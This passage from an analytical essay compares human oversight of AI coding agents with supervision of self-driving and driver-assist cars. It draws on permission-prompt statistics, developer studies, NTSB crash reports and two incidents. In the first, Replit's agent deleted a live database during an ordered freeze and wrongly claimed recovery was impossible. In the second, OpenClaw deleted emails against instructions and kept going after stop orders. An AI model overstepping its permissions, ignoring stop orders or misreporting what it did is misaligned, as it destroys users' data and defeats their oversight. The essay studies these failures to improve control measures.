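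The people who answer prompts are also not typical of all users, and the 97% excludes anyone who has switched the prompts off. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Many others had written broad rules. Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had a rule that allows certain shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Rules that let the agent do almost anything were therefore in use by about half of users in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

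Yan's participants were far more cautious, but they wrote their rules before answering any prompts. Claude Code users have often been answering prompts for weeks when they write theirs, so their rules may reflect irritation more than a considered view of the risk.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Approval rates don't measure damage, so Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

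Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level. This agrees with the experiment on testers, but the comparison has three weaknesses.

It covers only flagged sessions. If we ignore harm that the pipeline missed, the rate across all sessions is

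serious harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would cause more harm per session overall. The post gives no flagging rates.

People also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. A developer who works on live systems may prefer to approve each command, and mistakes on those systems can do more damage. The gap could therefore reflect differences in the work people do in each mode.

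The grading model may also share the automated check's tendency to treat vague requests as consent. It would then record some unauthorised actions as requested, and auto mode's 2.4% would not include them.

### Before, during and after a run

Logs record what people click, but not why. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work and identified four forms of oversight work.

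| Form | When it happens | Examples from the interviews | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Before the developer assigns a task | Listing what the agent may never delete; keeping a file of standing instructions | Developers know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control over it |
| Co-planning | Before the agent carries out the task | Drafting a plan with the agent; splitting the work into small tasks; writing the key lines of code as a guide | It is hard to judge how much detail the agent needs |
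| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Glancing at the log; stopping a run that has taken suspiciously long | The agent's account of its work can be wrong |
| Post hoc review | After the run | Reading the changed code; running tests; asking another model to check | The code is unfamiliar, and every fix calls for another review |

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the sequence partly reflects those questions. More surprisingly, developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had already split the work into small tasks, which an agent finishes quickly. One developer had also found that agents that went wrong did not recover when redirected, so it was better to stop them, rewrite the request and start again.

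The developers relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the finished work. Besides trusting plans and tests that passed, they skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer released a feature written in the programming language Go after knowing the language for a month. The developer reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted to not knowing Go well enough to judge.

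Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Developers who now leave agents running for hours may work differently.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers use their usual agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram how they worked. Sheridan had described supervisory control in five stages, in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. The developers' diagrams, unlike Sheridan's stages, separated monitoring from waiting. While waiting, developers planned the next job, supervised another agent or watched YouTube. Some alternated between monitoring and waiting. They read for a while, left, and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong when they returned.

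The developers also treated reviewing the finished work as a separate stage, after which they either gave the agent a new instruction or fixed the problem by hand when that was faster than explaining it. One advantage of this study is that the researchers watched people work, although developers thinking aloud for an audience may pay more attention than usual.

### What people report in surveys

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and based a survey on their answers. In the survey, 107 people answered the questions about permissions and could choose more than one way of overseeing an agent.

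| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Most people paid more attention when the work was important or risky (70.1%), and about a third paid less once the agent had proved reliable (31.8%). Some (42.1%) sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing, testing that the result ran, and shipping it.

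These answers probably overstate how careful the respondents are. Of the same 107 people, 70.1% said that they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully. The format also affects the answers. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of what agents do as partial or absent, while 73.0% of the survey's 115 respondents claimed to understand fully. Survey respondents could tick "full" without an interviewer asking them to explain.

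In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of 203 developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. That seems to contradict the interviews, in which monitoring was rare. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because someone who checks on the agent every ten minutes could truthfully say the same. Most turns also leave little time for watching, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic.

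Developers in that survey mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. People therefore seem to watch agents mainly to get the result they want, and may not notice a dangerous command that serves that result.

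Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. A likely explanation is that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but that adjustment depends on how accurately people answered.

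The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept only 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the others came from people who had finished too quickly, and a few came from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. Excluding rushed answers is sensible, but it may also have removed some people who rush through permission prompts.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than actions

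Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refused only 3% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Users often reject a plan to ask for a better one, whereas refusing a command usually just delays work they have already agreed to. The developers Park and colleagues observed revised plans with the agent until they were satisfied. If users rejected every version of a plan with the same 39% probability, they would see an average of 1 / 0.61 ≈ 1.6 versions, including the one they accepted.

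People are also better placed to judge a plan than the individual steps that carry it out. In the June study, Anthropic had a model list the decisions made in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. A user who asked for a contact list knows whether the plan describes the right one, but may have no opinion about a command that installs a database library, and so has little reason to reject it.

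A plan is also worth the time it takes to read. In a typical session, each user message set off about ten actions, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at the 240 words per minute assumed earlier. A mistake in the plan affects all ten actions, and developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they would rather correct a design at the start than change the code later.

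Some developers plan carefully so that they don't have to watch their agents work. Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit discussions, in which developers described writing detailed plans so that agents could run "for days without interruption". The researchers selected the discussions that covered supervision most fully, so the developers in them probably take a special interest in it.

Checking plans closely is useful, but a plan to "clean up the test data" looks sensible even if the agent later deletes the wrong database.

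### Whether watching is a move towards shared control

People who stop approving each action and start watching are still using traded control, even though they follow the work as it happens, as they would in shared control. The main change is that the agent keeps control for longer. Approving every command passes control back and forth every few seconds, while an experienced user may hand it over for half an hour.

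Watching an agent work can still preserve some of the awareness that drivers get from haptic guidance. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it was hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. Some of the developers Park and colleagues observed sent the agent further instructions while it worked, without stopping it. People who do this are at least still in the loop, while someone who clicks "yes" every ten seconds may be busier and less well informed.

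The benefit depends on people watching, and the developers' own diagrams suggest that many of them use the time for something else. The shift is therefore away from shared control in carrying out the work. Agents and people also seldom write code together. *SWE-chat* found that in most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it.

Planning, however, has moved toward shared control. Developers draft plans with the agent, argue about them, write parts themselves and then hand the plan over, much as the researchers using Cocoa edited a shared plan and then left most steps to the agent. Developers also seem to want control to change hands only at well-chosen moments. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 11 preferred the agent to report at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected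 happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Sharing the plan does little to prevent these bugs, because they usually enter the code after the developer has stopped looking.

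## Crashes and incidents in which people intervened too late

Logs and surveys mostly describe runs in which nothing went badly wrong. Crash investigations and incident reports trace events back from the harm, so they can show when a person lost the chance to prevent it. For cars, the best source is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning fault. For AI agents, we usually have only the user's account and news coverage of it.

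Case reports can't tell us how often handoffs fail, because they leave out the successful ones. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, counts 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars over about 18 months. In one of them, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. If no car had been parked there, the takeover would probably have worked and been left out of the count.

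### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash.

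| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Travels at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 seconds | Comes out of a curve 243 feet (74 metres) away, with the pedestrian in the next lane | Could now see the pedestrian, but is looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Is looking down |
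| 1 second | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Travels at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Starts to steer away |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian early but never determined that she was crossing. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The company relied on the operator to recognise real emergencies and take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began.

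The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. This may be about a second too short. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needs to stop from the time it would have taken to reach the pedestrian at full speed. But at the braking rate that the police measured, the car would have stopped in about 70 feet, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph, so only 1.1 seconds needed to be subtracted. The operator looked up at roughly the moment when even instant, full braking could no longer have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian.

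She had handled a handoff properly earlier on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came only a fifth of a second before impact. Abbink had this kind of failure in mind when he doubted that cars could recognise their limits in time.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully than they should. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB also blames Uber, which had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

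### Crashes with partial automation

Five days later, a Tesla using Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. The car moved left out of its lane into the paved area that separates the motorway from an exit ramp, and hit a barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver died. According to the NTSB report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), he did not respond because he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. Earlier damage had left the barrier unable to absorb the force of the crash as designed, which made his injuries worse.

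The automation in Tempe failed to act, while in Mountain View it steered the wrong way, like the "adversarial" automation in the Michigan experiment. A driver could have known that something was wrong as soon as the car left its lane. Someone holding the wheel might have felt it turn before seeing where the car was going, which is the benefit that Abbink claims for haptic guidance. But the driver, who was playing a game, would have needed his hands on the wheel to feel it. The NTSB also found that the car's ineffective driver monitoring made it easier for him to stop paying attention.

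More recent systems have not solved this problem. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two 2024 crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Shepardson reports that neither driver tried to brake and that three people died. In the San Antonio crash, the navigation system had probably distracted the driver. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

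Ford had a system for monitoring drivers' attention, but the NTSB concluded that it did not deal effectively with distraction. These drivers never took over, so giving them a few more seconds might not have helped. Haptic guidance would not have helped the Philadelphia driver either, because someone too drunk to supervise a car is also too drunk to steer it.

### Two agents that deleted data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was using an agent from Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. Both had told their agents to wait for permission.

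| | Lemkin and Replit's agent | Yue and OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing during a freeze, and always show proposed changes first | Suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told to |
| What the agent did | Deleted the live database | Began deleting emails |
| When the person could have known | When he returned to the project and the database was gone | While it was happening |
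| What the person did | Asked the agent what had happened | Sent orders to stop from her phone, then ran to the computer and shut down the agent |
| What could still be saved | The database, from an earlier checkpoint | At least the emails that the agent had not yet reached |

Lemkin could not have intervened in time, but the damage was reversible. According to SFist (2025), the agent claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that also covers database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. Lemkin relied on the agent that had made the mistake to tell him whether it could be undone. It would be safer for the harness to list the available checkpoints itself.

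The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this. The model produced this statement when Lemkin questioned it, so it is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database. Much of what we know about the case comes from Lemkin's posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) presents the deletion as his claim.

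Yue did more than any of the drivers. She noticed the problem while the agent was still deleting, knew what was wrong and tried to stop it, but her stop orders did not work. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes how she ordered the agent to stop twice, in different words, and then had to end its processes on the Mac mini. Readers pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in command, a message that says only "stop". If so, her orders may have reached the model as ordinary text for it to interpret. A person in a hurry is unlikely to remember the exact wording, so an interface should have a stop button that works whatever the model is doing.

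The agent probably ignored Yue's original instruction to wait because of compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session exceeds the limit, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue's inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary apparently left out her instruction.

She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well, and later called trusting it with the real one a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The small inbox could not have revealed this fault because it didn't hold enough text to trigger compaction, so more tests of the same size would have made her more confident without making the agent safer.

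The extent of the damage is unclear. Some reports say that the agent wiped the inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete emails". All of them rely on what Yue posted.

### Whether working alongside the machine would have helped

Shared control might have helped most in the Mountain View and Tempe crashes, where the person probably had time to act but was not looking. Drivers who steer have a stronger reason to watch the road, though people also use their phones in cars without any automation. Uber's rule was that operators hover their hands and feet over the controls as if they were sharing control, but they had no steering to do and could not feel what the software was about to do.

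It would have done little for Lemkin. He had already been working with the agent for nine days, and an agent can delete a database with a single command, before someone watching has finished reading the command. Yue could have gone through her inbox with the agent and deleted each email herself, which is close to what she had asked for. That would have been safe, but slow enough to defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

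### Whether a gate would have helped

Unlike the cars, both agents could have waited for hours. Lemkin and Yue had each tried to set up a gate by writing an instruction to the model, but this worked only if the instruction stayed in the model's context and the model followed it. A gate in the harness would have held each deletion until the user answered, even after compaction.

An approval request would have helped only if the user had answered it correctly. Lemkin would probably have refused, since he had ordered a freeze and any request to change the database would have looked wrong. Yue's answer is harder to predict. If the agent had asked about thousands of emails one at a time, she might have started approving them as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. A single request listing all the emails would have been easier to judge, but she could still have overlooked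 an important one.

An automated action check like Claude Code's might also have worked, since both users had explicitly forbidden the action. But the check would have failed if it had also received shortened versions of the user's messages, so it needs its own complete copy.

### Whether an automated limit would have helped

The best evidence for an automated limit comes from the Tempe crash. The test car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With its braking system on and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

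Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the same model either avoided hitting the dummy or slowed down significantly. This supports de Winter's view that emergency braking should not depend on the driver.

Limits also have drawbacks, as Uber's worry about false alarms shows. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at higher speeds, where needless braking could cause a crash.

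For agents, the simplest limit is to withhold access. Replit's agent could not have deleted the live database if it had been working on a copy, and OpenClaw did not need permission to delete emails in order to suggest which ones to delete. If an agent does need that permission, the harness can limit how fast it uses it:

emails deleted = deletions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

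Suppose Yue needed three minutes to notice the problem and reach her computer. An agent deleting five emails per second would remove 900 in that time, while one limited to a deletion every ten seconds would remove 18. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how limiting an agent's speed can reduce the damage it does before someone stops it. A speed limit would not have protected Lemkin's database, because a single command can delete all of it.

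Someone also has to keep the limits and the extra checks in place. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time. Yue's readers similarly suggested using a second OpenClaw to watch the first. That would help only if the second agent kept its own copy of the user's instructions and could stop the first without its cooperation.
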